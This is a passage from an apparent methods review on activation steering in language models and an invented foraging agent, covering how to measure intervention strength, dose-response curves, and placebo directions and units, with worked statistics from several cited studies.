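| Off-target KL | The average shift in output on neutral inputs | Which outputs shift, and the effect on other inputs |
| Shift in the manipulation check | The change in the readout's estimate | Everything the readout does not measure |

In the earlier example, adding (3, 4) turned the activation (4, −3) much further than it turned (40, −30). The raw coefficient and the vector length were the same both times, but the vector's length relative to the activation's differed tenfold.

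Differences of this size occur between real models. *Playing Devil's Advocate* tried strengths from 500 to 5,000 on a Gemma model but from 50 to 500 on a Qwen model, whose activations are shorter at the layer it edited. Even on the same scale, the same setting can be a different dose in different methods. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) tunes several methods from 0 to 1. For some of them the number is a fraction of the activation's length, and for others it is an interpolation weight, where 1 means full replacement.

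Measuring an intervention's strength in the wrong unit can contribute to a false finding. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, steered Qwen3 models of different sizes towards concepts such as Paris. Larger models seemed easier to steer when the experiment used raw vectors with a fixed coefficient and measured the probability of a target word. But the raw vector's length ranged from 0.12 to 0.27 of the activation's length across these models, so the same coefficient gave a relatively stronger intervention in some models than in others. When Wu and colleagues set the strength as a fraction of the activation's length and chose the layer and strength on separate concepts, they found no significant trend.

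The units were only part of the cause, because Wu and colleagues also found no significant trend with raw vectors when they used a stricter outcome, which compares the target word with a control word such as Tokyo. Their main estimate was that the effect rises by 0.31 for each doubling of model size, with a 95% interval from −0.11 to 0.73, so their results do not rule out an effect of model size.

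An angle alone does not fully describe the strength of an intervention either. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* rotated activations to a fixed cosine with a concept's direction, then varied their length. At a cosine of 0.7 (an angle of about 46 degrees), making the activations 20% longer than normal gave the lowest *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text. A modest increase in length reduced perplexity by a factor of up to 1.8 with little change in the concept's effect. Researchers who rotate activations should therefore report both the angle and the length.

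The shift in the manipulation check seems the most natural unit of strength, since the check measures the target variable directly. The energy researchers could raise the strength until the readout falls by 0.40, without looking at food-seeking. They could not then cite that fall as evidence that the edit worked, because they had tuned the edit to produce it. They would need a second, separately trained readout to check the result. Interventions that shift the check equally can also have different side effects, as gratitude and elevation did in Fan's priming study.

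### Why equal lengths can have unequal effects

Off-target KL measures dose by what the edit does to the policy's output. For small edits, a simple formula relates it to the vector. Let p₀(a) be the probability of action a without the edit and p_c(a) its probability at strength c. The divergence on one input is

KL(c) = Σ p₀(a) · [ln p₀(a) − ln p_c(a)].

At c = 0 the divergence is zero. Its slope there is also zero, because the probabilities always add up to 1, so any small gains and losses cancel. The leading term therefore depends on c². Write g_a for the gradient of ln p(a), the vector that records how fast the log probability of action a changes with each activation. The second derivative at c = 0 is

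Σ p₀(a) · (g_a·v)² = vᵀFv, where F = Σ p₀(a) · g_a g_aᵀ.

F is the *Fisher information* matrix, and vᵀFv is a single number that measures how strongly the output responds to the direction v. Averaging F over the neutral inputs gives the formula that Luo and colleagues use for the off-target KL, κ:

κ ≈ ½c²vᵀFv.

Consider a policy with two equally likely actions, and two vectors of length 1. At c = 1, vector A changes the log odds of the actions by 4, and vector B changes them by 1. For this policy, vᵀFv is a quarter of the squared change, so it is 4 for A and 0.25 for B. The formula then gives κ ≈ 2 for A and κ ≈ 0.125 for B, a 16-fold difference between vectors of the same length.

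To give both vectors an off-target KL of 0.10, the researchers solve the formula for c:

c = √(2κ / vᵀFv).

This gives c ≈ 0.22 for A and c ≈ 0.89 for B. Vector B must be about four times as long as A to disturb the policy by the same amount.

The same approximation explains why equal KL can be a useful basis for comparison. A small edit changes a behavioural score s by about c·(v·∇s), where ∇s is the gradient of the score. Substituting the value of c above gives

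change in s ≈ √(2κ) · (v·∇s) / √(vᵀFv).

Once κ is fixed, the change depends on how much the vector moves the score relative to how much it disturbs the output on neutral inputs. Giving vectors equal length does not control for that disturbance.

The formula is accurate only for small edits. In the two-action example, the exact divergence is ln cosh(x/2), where x is the change in the log odds. At the matched strengths, the divergence is 0.097 for both vectors, close to the intended 0.10. At c = 1 it is 1.33 for A and 0.12 for B, so the true ratio is about 11, while the formula gives 16.

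The formula can also fail abruptly. Many networks contain units that output zero until their input becomes positive. Suppose an edit acts only through such a unit, whose input is −0.5. Raising the input slightly, say to −0.1, changes nothing, so vᵀFv is zero and the formula predicts no effect at any strength. But a stronger edit that raises the input to 0.1 turns the unit on and can change the policy's output. Researchers should therefore use the formula to choose a starting strength, then run the edited network to measure the actual divergence.

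### Fitting the strength on neutral inputs

Luo and colleagues search for the strength at which each vector produces an off-target KL between 0.09 and 0.11, averaged over 16 tokens on a set of neutral prompts. They don't use the behavioural scores in this search, which makes it much harder to pick a strength that gives the desired result only by chance or through added disruption.

The target of 0.10 is still a choice, so researchers should fix it before they see any outcome. If they tried 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20 and reported the most impressive result, they would reintroduce the circularity. Luo and colleagues caution that matching KL "fixes an operating point rather than a dose". An effect at 0.10 does not show what the same vector would do at 0.20, and the strength needed to reach 0.10 depends on the prompts, the number of tokens and the model.

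The choice of neutral inputs matters because a selective edit may hardly affect them. If a vector changes the output only when food is in view, and the neutral inputs contain no food, the search will keep increasing the vector's strength to reach an average divergence of 0.10. The edit may then be far stronger than intended when the agent sees food. The average can also hide uneven effects, since a divergence of 10 on one input in a hundred and zero on the rest gives the same average as 0.10 on every input.

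Neutral inputs are easier to find for a language model than for the foraging agent. A prompt about geography is plausibly unrelated to sycophancy, but low energy might affect what the agent does in almost any situation.

### Setting a limit on damage

Raj allows the behaviour to influence the choice of strength but limits the damage an edit may do. His procedure has four steps:

1. Build a steering vector for each behaviour.
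2. Choose the layer that gives the largest behavioural effect on validation questions.
3. At that layer, try strengths on a fixed grid and keep the one with the largest behavioural effect that does not exceed a limit on lost accuracy.
4. Freeze the layer and strength, then test them on new questions.

The limit applies to three benchmarks, which cover academic knowledge, science questions and common sense. A strength passes only if the lower confidence bound for the change in accuracy stays within the limit on all three. If no strength is both useful and safe, the procedure sets the strength to zero.

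Raj tested four models on seven behaviours, steering each behaviour up and down, for 56 cases at each limit. A setting passed if its behavioural effect and its accuracy both carried over to the new questions.

| Limit on lost accuracy | Cases with a strength above zero | Behavioural effect held up | Accuracy held up | Both held up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 24 | 23 | 9 | 9 (37.5%) |
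| 3 percentage points | 55 | 48 | 44 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 percentage points | 56 | – | – | 43 (76.8%) |

At the 1-point limit, almost every behavioural effect held up, but most of the accuracy results did not. Selection probably contributed to this, because keeping the strongest edit that passes favours edits whose damage happened to look small on the first set of questions. This procedure can therefore understate an edit's damage, unlike the searches described earlier, which exaggerate its benefit.

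The 1-point limit is also very strict for benchmarks of this size. Suppose an edit changes 3% of the answers on a benchmark of 1,500 questions, correcting as many as it makes wrong. The measured change has a standard error of about 0.45 points, so its lower bound lies roughly 0.7 to 0.9 points below the estimate. An edit that does no net harm will therefore often fail. Raj acknowledges that the low survival rate may partly reflect this uncertainty.

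The limit covers only what the benchmarks measure. With the settings chosen at the 3-point limit, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.63% on average and tended to rise more when the added vector was longer relative to the activations. The behavioural effects also depended on the format of the test. Raj had chosen the settings using questions with two possible answers. When the models wrote freely, their average sycophancy score rose from 2.29 to 2.77 with positive steering and fell to 1.35 with negative steering, on a scale from 0 to 4. But positive and negative steering both raised the hallucination score, from 1.86 to about 2.08.

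This procedure suits researchers who want to know how far they can steer a model before the side effects become unacceptable. It is less suited to estimating how much a variable normally influences behaviour, because it selects the most effective setting.

### Reporting every strength

Researchers can report the effect at every strength they tried, as a *dose-response curve*, instead of picking the strength with the best result. If the energy edit does nothing, the results at ten strengths will scatter around zero, and readers will see that the 7.7-point rise was chance.

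Zhang (2026), in *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models*, proposes a standard way to measure such curves. The layer, position and direction of the edit stay fixed while a multiplier changes its strength. For an outcome that is a single number, progress at each strength is

(edited score − starting score) / (target score − starting score).

Progress is 0 when nothing has changed and 1 when the edit reaches the target. Zhang's procedure fits the base strengths to move behaviour towards the target, so high progress at a multiplier of 1 partly results from the fitting. Progress at other multipliers is more informative. Zhang also reports a rank correlation between strength and progress, but this can be high even when progress eventually falls as strength increases. For example, if progress at five increasing strengths is 0.2, 0.4, 0.7, 1.0 and 0.6, the correlation is 0.7.

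Such reversals are to be expected. Wu and colleagues found that the effect of steering peaked at low to intermediate strengths and then fell. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) explains this pattern with a simplified language model. In this model, steering with strength c multiplies each token's probability by e^(cM) and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. M is the token's log odds, a measure of how much more likely the token is in texts that have the target property than in texts that lack it.

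Suppose three tokens have M values of 0, 2 and 3 and begin with probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%.

| Strength, c | Token with M = 0 | Token with M = 2 | Token with M = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2 | 9% | 50% | 41% |
| 3 | 1% | 31% | 69% |
| 4 | <1% | 14% | 86% |

As strength increases, the middle token's probability rises while the first token's falls, then drops as the third token's rises. A researcher who measured only the middle token would report a rise of 41 points at strength 2 and 5 points at strength 4. At very large strengths, the token with the highest M has nearly all the probability, whatever the prompt. Taimeskhanov and colleagues confirmed their main predictions on eleven language models. They also found that the peak's position depends on the prompt, so an average curve may describe few individual prompts well.

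The low end of the curve helps separate a specific effect from general disruption. For small edits, the change in a behavioural score is proportional to the strength c, while the KL divergence is proportional to c², so halving c halves the change in the score but cuts the divergence to a quarter. If food-seeking rises only at strengths where the divergence is already large, disruption is a plausible explanation. A straight line through zero is better evidence of a specific effect, but it does not rule out every route other than the intended one, because directly raising the output for "step towards the food" would also produce a straight line.

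### Installing a value from another run

An additive edit moves every activation by the same amount, so it can produce values that no real agent could have. For example, lowering represented energy by 0.40 takes an agent at 0.20 to −0.20. Researchers can avoid this by instead copying a value that occurred naturally.

The experimenters run the policy twice from the same state, changing only the energy input, which is 0.80 in one run and 0.40 in the other. They copy the relevant activations from the low-energy run into the high-energy run and observe the next action. The edit has no coefficient to tune because the low-energy run determines its size. An agent whose energy is already 0.40 receives no change, so the same procedure includes a sham run.

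When an intervention copies from a donor run, its strength still depends on which donor is chosen. Copying from a run with an energy of 0.60 changes the energy by 0.20, while copying from a run at 0.10 changes it by 0.70. Researchers who tried several donors and reported only the most effective one would be using the outcome to choose the strength. They should choose donors by a rule, such as always using a run at 0.40, or report the effect for donors across the whole range. The same applies to the number of layers and positions they copy, since replacing more of the network usually has a larger effect.

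A donor's activations also carry information besides the target variable, as the maze donors with cheese in the same place showed. *What Would Falsify It?* recommends measuring how far each edit moves the activations. One language model it tested passed the test for a specific effect, but the edits being compared differed in size, which weakens the causal conclusion.

Installing natural values does not help if researchers used the outcome to choose where to install them. Distributed alignment search, for example, has no strength setting, but it learns its direction from the outputs it is meant to explain.

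### Choosing the layer is also a choice of outcome

A researcher who fits the strength on neutral inputs can still introduce circularity by testing every layer and keeping the one with the largest effect. Raj first steers at every layer of the network, then tries nine strengths at each of nine neighbouring layers. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) also selects its layers and strength by their effect on behaviour. Both studies then test on new questions, and in *Where Steering Signals Come From* the preferred sources for building steering vectors kept an advantage of between 0.198 and 0.414 in steering success. The results are therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but they describe the layers where steering works best, which may not be the layers where the policy normally uses the variable.

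*What Would Falsify It?* takes a stricter approach. It uses separate data to choose a layer by what the layer represents, never by the effect of the intervention. The energy researchers could likewise choose the layer where a readout estimates energy most accurately in unedited runs. This avoids circularity but can miss the effect, because the policy may not rely on the layer where energy is easiest to read. A null result would then apply only to that layer.

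Fixing one layer for every model in advance avoids selection bias, but it can also make some models look much harder to steer than they are. Wu and colleagues first steered five Qwen3 models two thirds of the way through the network, at a fixed relative strength. The share of concepts that passed their tests was 0.50, 0.88, 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25, from the smallest model to the largest. They then chose the layer and strength using separate concepts. The selected layer was about 80% of the way through every model, and the shares were 0.71, 1.00, 0.79, 0.79 and 0.75. The two sets of results come from different procedures, so they are not exactly comparable.

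Researchers who choose the layer by its effect on behaviour should put the placebo through the same search. In the example with ten strengths at each of eight layers, a useless edit would typically lead by about 12 points if the best of its 80 settings were compared with a single placebo setting.

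## Comparisons with placebo directions and placebo units

The direction of a placebo vector can be too different from the treatment's or too similar to it. Almost any real steering vector will have a stronger effect than a placebo whose direction is unrelated to the treatment's, but a placebo that shares a lot with the treatment may reproduce the effect because it contains what is being tested. Researchers have tried several compromises, including placebos that alter individual units (single activations) instead of adding a vector.

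| Placebo | What it keeps | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction of equal length | The length, layer and timing of the edit | Everything about the direction |
| Random direction in the main activation subspace | Also the few directions along which activations vary most | The treatment's particular mix of those directions |
| Direction rebuilt with shuffled labels | The examples and the averaging | The consistent link between label and activation, though not always fully |
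| Direction for another concept | The method, and a contrast between real examples | The target concept, replaced by a different one |
| Exact negation | The line the vector lies on, and its length | Only the sign |
| Random units | The number of units, and sometimes their layers or activity | The reason for choosing those units |

The exact negation of the target vector contains all of the target content in reverse, so it is not really a placebo. It is still useful because the effects of disruption usually don't depend on the vector's sign. If adding the energy vector makes the invented agent seek food more often, subtracting it should make the agent do so less often. If both raise food-seeking, the vector is probably just disturbing the policy.

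Some networks respond to structured directions in general, as the Qwen model tested by Shih and colleagues did. For these networks, a direction for another concept, such as "threat nearby", is a stricter comparison than a random direction. However, the other concept may have a real effect, since a threat might well stop the agent from looking for food.

### Why random directions are nearly perpendicular to the treatment

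Rotate the axes so that the treatment vector points along the first one. Its cosine with a random direction of length 1 is then simply that direction's first entry. The squares of the d entries add up to 1, and no axis is special, so each square averages 1/d. The cosines therefore centre on zero with a standard deviation of

1/√d.

The cosine between a random direction and the treatment has a standard deviation of 0.71 with two activations, so a random direction often points roughly the same way as the treatment. With the 32 numbers per square that Bush and colleagues edited in the Sokoban agent, the standard deviation is 0.18, and chance resemblance to the treatment may be part of the reason their random vectors varied so much. In Qwen3-14B, a language model with 5,120 activations at each layer, it is 0.014. A cosine of 0.5 would then be about 36 standard deviations from the average, which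 makes drawing such a direction at random practically impossible.

Drawing more random directions does not help with this, because they all lie nearly at right angles to the treatment. A steering vector that beats them has a larger effect than unrelated directions, but it might still do no better than a vector 60 degrees away from it.

### An audit with three placebo families

Luo and colleagues tested a steering vector meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic. The vector raised the log odds of the intended answer over its alternative by an average of 4.23 across 128 questions. They compared this with the effects of 320 random directions, 320 directions from the subspace spanned by the eight main directions of variation, and 320 directions rebuilt with shuffled labels. Every vector had the same off-target KL.

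If the treatment were just another member of a placebo family, it would be equally likely to take any rank among the B placebos and itself. That gives the permutation p-value:

p = (1 + number of placebos with an effect at least as large) / (B + 1).

With no such placebo among 320, p is 1/321 ≈ 0.0031. Luo and colleagues tripled this to 0.0093 to correct for testing three families. The corrected value is below the threshold of 0.01 that they had set in advance.

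| Placebo family | 95th percentile of the effect | Placebos at least as strong as the treatment | Corrected p | Spread of cosines with the treatment | Cosine of 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 | 0.0093 (pass) | 0.014 | 0% |
| Main subspace | 3.84 | 0 | 0.0093 (pass) | 0.338 | 7.8% |
| Shuffled labels | 4.12 | 4 | 0.0156 (fail) | 0.577 | 25.3% |

The spread for the main subspace is slightly below 1/√8 ≈ 0.354, the value for a treatment that lies entirely in this eight-dimensional subspace. This implies that roughly nine tenths of the steering vector's squared length lies in the subspace, so the vector differs from these placebos mainly in how it combines the same eight directions.

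The random directions raised the score by 1.12 on average, or 26.5% of the treatment's effect. A random direction and its opposite are equally likely, so any effect that reverses with the sign should cancel out in the average. The increase must therefore come from something that moves the score the same way for either sign, perhaps a general disturbance that makes the model less inclined to agree.

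Subtracting the average placebo effect from the treatment effect, which gives 4.23 − 1.12 = 3.11 for the concept, removes too much if the treatment effect is the sum of a signed part that reverses under negation and a general part that does not. The treatment changed the score by 4.23 and its exact negation changed it by −3.90, so under this assumption the general part is only (4.23 − 3.90)/2 ≈ 0.17. If the general part were 1.12, the negation would have changed the score by −3.11 + 1.12 ≈ −2.0.

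Luo and colleagues also grouped the placebos by their cosine with the treatment. The groups below contain 846 of the 960.

| Average cosine | Placebos | Change in score | Share of the treatment's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.88 | 31 | −3.40 | −80% |
| −0.49 | 60 | −0.70 | −17% |
| −0.12 | 102 | +1.09 | 26% |
| 0.00 | 374 | +1.23 | 29% |
| 0.12 | 53 | +2.31 | 54% |
| 0.30 | 82 | +3.07 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 63 | +3.60 | 85% |
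| 0.69 | 55 | +3.84 | 91% |
| 0.90 | 26 | +4.13 | 97% |

Direction matters, because vectors pointing the opposite way reverse the effect. But a vector about 70 degrees away from the treatment still produces nearly three quarters of the treatment's effect, and the curve is almost flat from there on. The audit therefore supports the claim that the model responds to a broad range of directions on the treatment's side, but it does not single out the steering vector as *the* direction for sycophancy.

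The treatment also had to pass a second test, based on the questions where it worked worst. Luo and colleagues took the seventh-smallest of the 128 individual effects, which was −1.50, so the vector pushed the model substantially the wrong way on at least seven questions. This result was no better than that of the placebos in any family (corrected p between 0.79 and 0.97). The treatment had to pass both tests against all three families, so the overall verdict was negative. Luo and colleagues do not know how sensitive the second test is, so they treat the verdict as a failure to establish the claim, not as evidence against it.

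They note other limits on the result. They fixed the placebo families and thresholds in advance but analysed the cosines only afterwards. The groups mix different kinds of placebo, and they did not assign the cosines at random. The result comes from one behaviour, one layer of one model and one way of building the vector. Whether the curve looks similar elsewhere is, in their words, "the most important question we leave open".

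All three comparisons are limited because, in the pairs used to build the vector, the intended answer always began with "No" and its alternative with "Yes". The vector may therefore partly represent answering "No" as well as the intended concept. Shuffling the labels swaps the word and the concept together, so it cannot separate them, and random directions contain neither. Separating them requires a different outcome, such as the model's answers to questions on which the user is right.

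### How a shuffled placebo can contain the treatment

To shuffle the labels, researchers swap the two members of each pair of examples with probability one half, then average the differences as before. This should remove the concept from the average, because about half the differences now have the opposite sign and mostly cancel the others.

In the extreme case, every pair has exactly the same difference. With 128 pairs, the coin flips nearly cancel, and the average typically shrinks to 1/√128, about 9% of its original length. It still lies exactly on the treatment's line, so when the researchers scale the placebo up by about 11 to match the treatment, they get back either the treatment or its negation.

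Real pairs agree less than this. Write dᵢ for the difference in pair i and u for the treatment's direction, scaled to length 1. Luo and colleagues show that the spread of the cosines is approximately

A = √(average of (dᵢ·u)²) / √(average of ‖dᵢ‖²),

where ‖dᵢ‖ is the length of the difference. If half the differences are (3, 4) and half are (3, −4), the treatment points along (1, 0). Each difference has length 5, of which 3 lies along the treatment, so A is 0.6. The number of pairs does not appear in the formula, so collecting more of them does not make the placebo any cleaner.

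In the audit, A was 0.606, close to the measured spread of 0.577. Luo and colleagues then simulated shuffles for 21 combinations of model, layer and dataset, using only models from two related Qwen series, and found spreads between 0.44 and 0.92. The correlation between A and these spreads was 0.979. Researchers can calculate A from the stored activations without running the model again.

The four shuffled placebos that matched or beat the treatment had cosines of 0.80, 0.86, 0.87 and 0.93 with it. The treatment would have passed with two fewer such placebos. The p-value of 0.0156 is still valid if the two members of each pair would be interchangeable without the concept. But a steering vector is unlikely to beat all the placebos when a quarter of them point within 60 degrees of it and pointing even closer to it barely increases the effect. Failing this comparison is therefore weak evidence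 against a concept, although passing it would be strong evidence that the labels matter.

Researchers can reduce the overlap by swapping exactly half of the pairs, which cancels whatever all the pairs share. Luo and colleagues did this in a later experiment, in blocks of 16 pairs. Researchers can also subtract the treatment's component from every shuffled vector. With either method, the argument from equally likely ranks no longer strictly holds. For balanced shuffles, this is because the real labelling swaps no pairs and so is not one of them.

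### Why another study's placebos averaged almost zero

Raj ran similar comparisons and got an apparently different result. He tested three kinds of placebo, with 20 of each at every one of the 109 distinct settings that his procedure had selected across four models and seven behaviours. The placebos were random directions of the same length as the steering vector, shuffled directions of that length, and random directions scaled to match the steering vector's off-target KL, which he measured on 48 prompts about the other six behaviours.

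The table gives the average gain in the probability of the target answer. Each percentage is the share of settings at which the steering vector exceeded the 97.5th percentile of its 20 placebos.

| Model (settings) | Steering vector | Random, equal length | Shuffled labels | Random, equal KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (23) | 0.168 | 0.004 (96%) | 0.002 (96%) | 0.014 (91%) |
| Llama 3.1 (32) | 0.088 | −0.001 (91%) | 0.003 (53%) | 0.000 (84%) |
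| Mistral (30) | 0.163 | 0.002 (100%) | 0.009 (70%) | 0.001 (80%) |
| Qwen2.5 (24) | 0.081 | 0.000 (100%) | −0.011 (79%) | 0.001 (83%) |

For shuffled labels, the two studies disagree less than the averages suggest. A shuffled vector is as likely to point with the treatment as against it, so strong effects in both directions average out to almost zero. At 15 of the 32 settings in Llama 3.1, at least one of the 20 shuffled placebos matched or beat the steering vector, as one would expect if some of them pointed in nearly the same direction as it.

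The effect of random directions varies from a quarter of the treatment's effect to practically none, and this difference is still unexplained. It could come from the averaging, the outcome or the dose.

Raj averages over settings that steer a behaviour up and settings that steer it down, counting movement in the intended direction as a gain, so a general drift can cancel out. For example, if any disturbance raised sycophancy by 0.03, a random placebo would score +0.03 at a setting meant to raise sycophancy and −0.03 at one meant to lower it, for an average of zero. Luo and colleagues steered their placebos towards a single goal, so a general drift stayed in their average.

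The outcome measure also differs. A rise of 1.12 in the log odds takes a probability from 50% to 75%, but only from 98% to 99.3%. If Raj's models were already nearly certain of many answers, measuring probabilities would hide much of the effect of both the placebo and the steering vector, so it cannot easily explain why the placebo's share is so small.

As for *dose*, Luo and colleagues held the off-target KL near 0.10 over 16 tokens. Raj measured it on the next token alone and matched each placebo to the KL his steering vector produced, so the dose varied between settings. If general drift grows with the square of the strength, a weaker dose would shrink it faster than it would shrink a signed effect. But Raj deliberately chose strong settings, and his KL-matched placebos still averaged at most 0.014.

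The averaging seems the most likely explanation, because it would cancel out a general drift of any size. Averaging the placebos separately for upward and downward steering would test this. Until that is done, Raj's near-zero averages are good evidence that random vectors do not push behaviours in whichever direction the experimenter wants, but poor evidence that random vectors have no effect.

### Placebos that change the behaviour

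A placebo's own effect can change how large the treatment's effect appears. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* steered the language model OLMo towards or away from social events (those that change the relations between characters) as it wrote stories. The placebo was one random vector, orthogonal to the steering vector and of equal length. Each condition had 100 stories with matched seeds. The figures are percentage-point changes in the share of events that are social.

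| Comparison | Strength 16 | Strength 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Random vector, compared with no vector | −6.6 | −7.8 |
| Steering towards, compared with no vector | +17.1 | +26.1 |
| Steering towards, compared with the random vector | +23.7 | +33.9 |
| Steering away, compared with no vector | −24.4 | −32.7 |
| Steering away, compared with the random vector | −17.8 | −24.9 |

The random vector lowers the share of social events, so using it as the baseline makes steering towards them look more effective and steering away from them look less effective. Whether it is the right baseline depends on why it had an effect. If any disturbance reduces social events, the effects of both steering vectors include that reduction, and the random vector is the fairer baseline. If this particular vector happens to carry some relevant content, using it as the baseline distorts both results.

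The exact opposite of the random vector would help to decide. A general disturbance should lower the share again, while relevant content should raise it. The steering vector's two signs already give a hint. Their effects average −3.6 points at strength 16 and −3.3 at strength 32, which suggests a general drift about half as large as the random vector's effect. (At strength 32, steering away leaves only 8% of events social, so it has little room to go lower.)

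In a pilot with another model, Gemma, all 30 stories became incoherent at strengths 16 and 32, whether the researchers steered towards social events or away from them. These stories contained no events, so they scored zero. No story became incoherent under the placebo, a random vector of the same length. If the researchers had only steered away from social events, the drop of about 24 points at strength 16 would therefore have looked like a highly specific effect. Steering towards social events produced the same drop, which showed that it came from damage to the text.

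Some disturbances change a policy's preferred action only because two actions were nearly tied. If their probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49, almost any push may change which one is preferred. Suppose the researchers test the invented agent on 1,000 recorded states, 200 of them fragile in this way. Any vector changes the preferred action in half of the fragile states. In the other 800, the energy vector changes it in 10% and a random vector in 1%. Overall, the energy vector changes 180 actions and a random vector 108, so the placebo seems to have more than half the effect of the treatment.

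The researchers can reject fragile states by trying five random vectors on each state and dropping any state where one of them changes the action. About 6 of the fragile states and 761 of the others remain. In these states, the energy vector changes about 10% of actions and a new random vector changes about 1.4%. The random vector must be new because the screening removed every state where the original five changed the action. The result applies only to states in which the policy has a firm preference, and those may not be the states where energy normally determines the action.

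### Placebo units and a hazard assessment

Researchers who switch off individual units need placebo units. Zhou (2026), in *FearCaut-Qwen*, gives a thorough example using a model that labels buildings green, yellow or red from photographs taken after an earthquake. The model labelled only 10 of 37 unsafe buildings red, and no other buildings. Because fear makes people more cautious, Zhou looked for a representation of fear in the model and tested whether it could change these decisions.

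Zhou used photographs of frightening and neutral scenes but excluded any that showed damaged buildings or disasters, because the method might otherwise have just found units that detect rubble. The search found 256 units. Setting them to zero cut the model's recognition of frightening images by 12.9 percentage points, or 9 of 70 images, and hardly affected its recognition of other emotions. Zhou then repeated the test with 20 sets of each kind of placebo unit.

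| Placebo units | What they share with the fear units | Upper end of the 95% range for lost recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Their number | 1.4 points |
| Layer-matched | Also the number in each layer | 2.2 points |
| Activity-matched | Layer and typical activation, within 10% where possible | 2.2 points |
| Selected with shuffled labels | The whole selection procedure | 5.0 points |

The shuffled selection is the most demanding placebo. A search through many units tends to pick those with large or unusual responses, which may be influential whatever they represent. Running the whole search on meaningless labels finds units that have this advantage but don't represent the concept. The upper limit for these units was more than twice that for the other placebos, but still well below 12.9.

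The same 256 units had little effect on how the model posted the buildings. Amplifying them led the model to post one more unsafe building as red, and so did setting them to zero. A steering vector built from the same images raised the number of unsafe buildings posted as red from 10 to 28, and its negation reduced the number to zero. A random vector of equal length gave 12, and a vector for happiness gave 11.

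Along with the 18 extra correct postings, the fear vector produced 10 false ones among the 28 buildings that were not unsafe. Zhou therefore concludes that it lowered the amount of evidence the model needs before it posts red, and did not help the model recognise damage. The random vector added two correct postings and two false ones, so it may also have had an effect, but four postings are too few to support a firm conclusion.

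Fear may not be the best name for what the vector changed. Nearly all of its effect arose while the model was describing the photographs, before it reasoned about them. Yet the damage in these descriptions was more severe on average whether Zhou added or subtracted the vector, while the postings moved in opposite directions. The model therefore did not post more buildings as red simply because it saw more damage.

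The happiness vector makes it unlikely that any emotional content would have the same effect, but it leaves open whether another negative emotion would work as well as fear. Zhou had planned to use sadness, but every positive strength of the sadness vector failed the check that Zhou required before using a vector on the buildings. To pass, the model had to recognise emotions at least 85% as well as normal and give the target emotion as its answer no more than 80% of the time. With the sadness vector, it called at least 98.6% of images sad. Zhou also set each strength relative to the length of that emotion's own vector, so the fear and happiness vectors may have differed in length.

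### How many placebos are enough

With B placebos, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), as in the tests on randomised networks. If none of them matches the treatment, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of the placebo family that would match it is 1 − 0.05^(1/B), which is large when B is small.

| Placebos (B) | Smallest possible p | Smallest p after correcting for three families | Share of stronger placebos still plausible |
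|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 45% |
| 20 | 0.048 | 0.14 | 14% |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 0.030 | 3% |
| 320 | 0.0031 | 0.0093 | 0.9% |

Luo and colleagues ran into this limit with 100 placebos per family, which could not have met their threshold of 0.01 whatever the result, so they moved to 320. Raj used 20 placebos per setting, which allow p = 0.048 at best, so he treats his percentages as descriptive. Zhou tried five random vectors on the buildings, at twice the main strength. The fear vector's effect was nearly six times the largest effect from a random vector, but p was still 1/6 ≈ 0.17 because there were only five placebos.

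Pooling different kinds of placebo can make the evidence look stronger than it is. Zhou's matched units gave p = 0.048 against each of the four kinds, and combining all 80 placebo sets gave p = 0.012. But 60 of those sets did not go through a selection procedure, so they add nothing to the comparison with units selected by chance, which has only 20 draws.

Adding test cases does not make up for having too few placebos. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* tests one random vector on 100 stories and reports a 95% interval from −11.2 to −1.9 points for its effect at strength 16. That interval describes how this vector affects stories in general, but it does not show how much the effect would differ with another random vector. The paper acknowledges that a single direction is a limited control.

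Correcting for many comparisons raises the number of draws needed. Another analysis in the same study made 1,300 comparisons with 10,000 random resamples each. It used the same kind of formula, so the smallest possible p-value was about 0.0001. The strictest threshold after correction was about 0.00004, so no result could have been significant, and the study rightly does not treat the lack of significant results as evidence of no difference. Researchers can calculate how many draws they need before running an experiment. For example, to reach 0.01 after correcting for comparisons with three placebo families, they need at least 300 placebos in each.

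## Matching on behaviour when behaviour is the outcome

Researchers have to decide how strong to make each placebo, however many they draw. A placebo with the same norm as the treatment may disturb the policy far less, which makes it easy for the treatment to show a larger effect. Strengthening the placebo until it changes the behaviour as much as the treatment does removes this imbalance, but then the two can no longer differ on that behaviour, which is the outcome the experiment was meant to explain.

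Placebos used in practice can be very weak. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) finds units in Llama-3.1-8B that respond to one language and shifts them towards their average activation for other languages. The placebo shifts the same number of random units, in the same layers, by the same number of standard deviations. The treatment scored 1.395 on the study's measure of damage to the chosen language, and the placebo scored 0.013, about 1% as much. The study also halved the placebo's shift, found even less damage, and concluded that dose does not explain the result. But weakening a placebo that already does almost nothing cannot show that it was strong enough, which would require testing a larger shift.

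### Scaling away the difference

In the invented example, the energy edit lowered the readout's estimate by 0.40 and raised food-seeking by 20 points, while its equal-norm placebo lowered the estimate by 0.02 and raised food-seeking by 6 points. If both of the placebo's effects grow in proportion to its length, the researchers need a placebo 20/6 ≈ 3.3 times as long to match the edit's effect on food-seeking.

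| | Change in the readout's estimate | Change in food-seeking |
|---|---|---|
| Energy edit | −0.40 | +20 points |
| Placebo, equal length | −0.02 | +6 points |
| Placebo, 3.3 times as long | −0.07 | +20 points |

The researchers chose the placebo length that makes the difference in food-seeking zero, so the difference would be zero whatever effect energy has. Treating this longer placebo as an equal disturbance is equivalent to setting r to 3⅓ in the earlier correction for the side path, which makes the estimated effect of energy zero.

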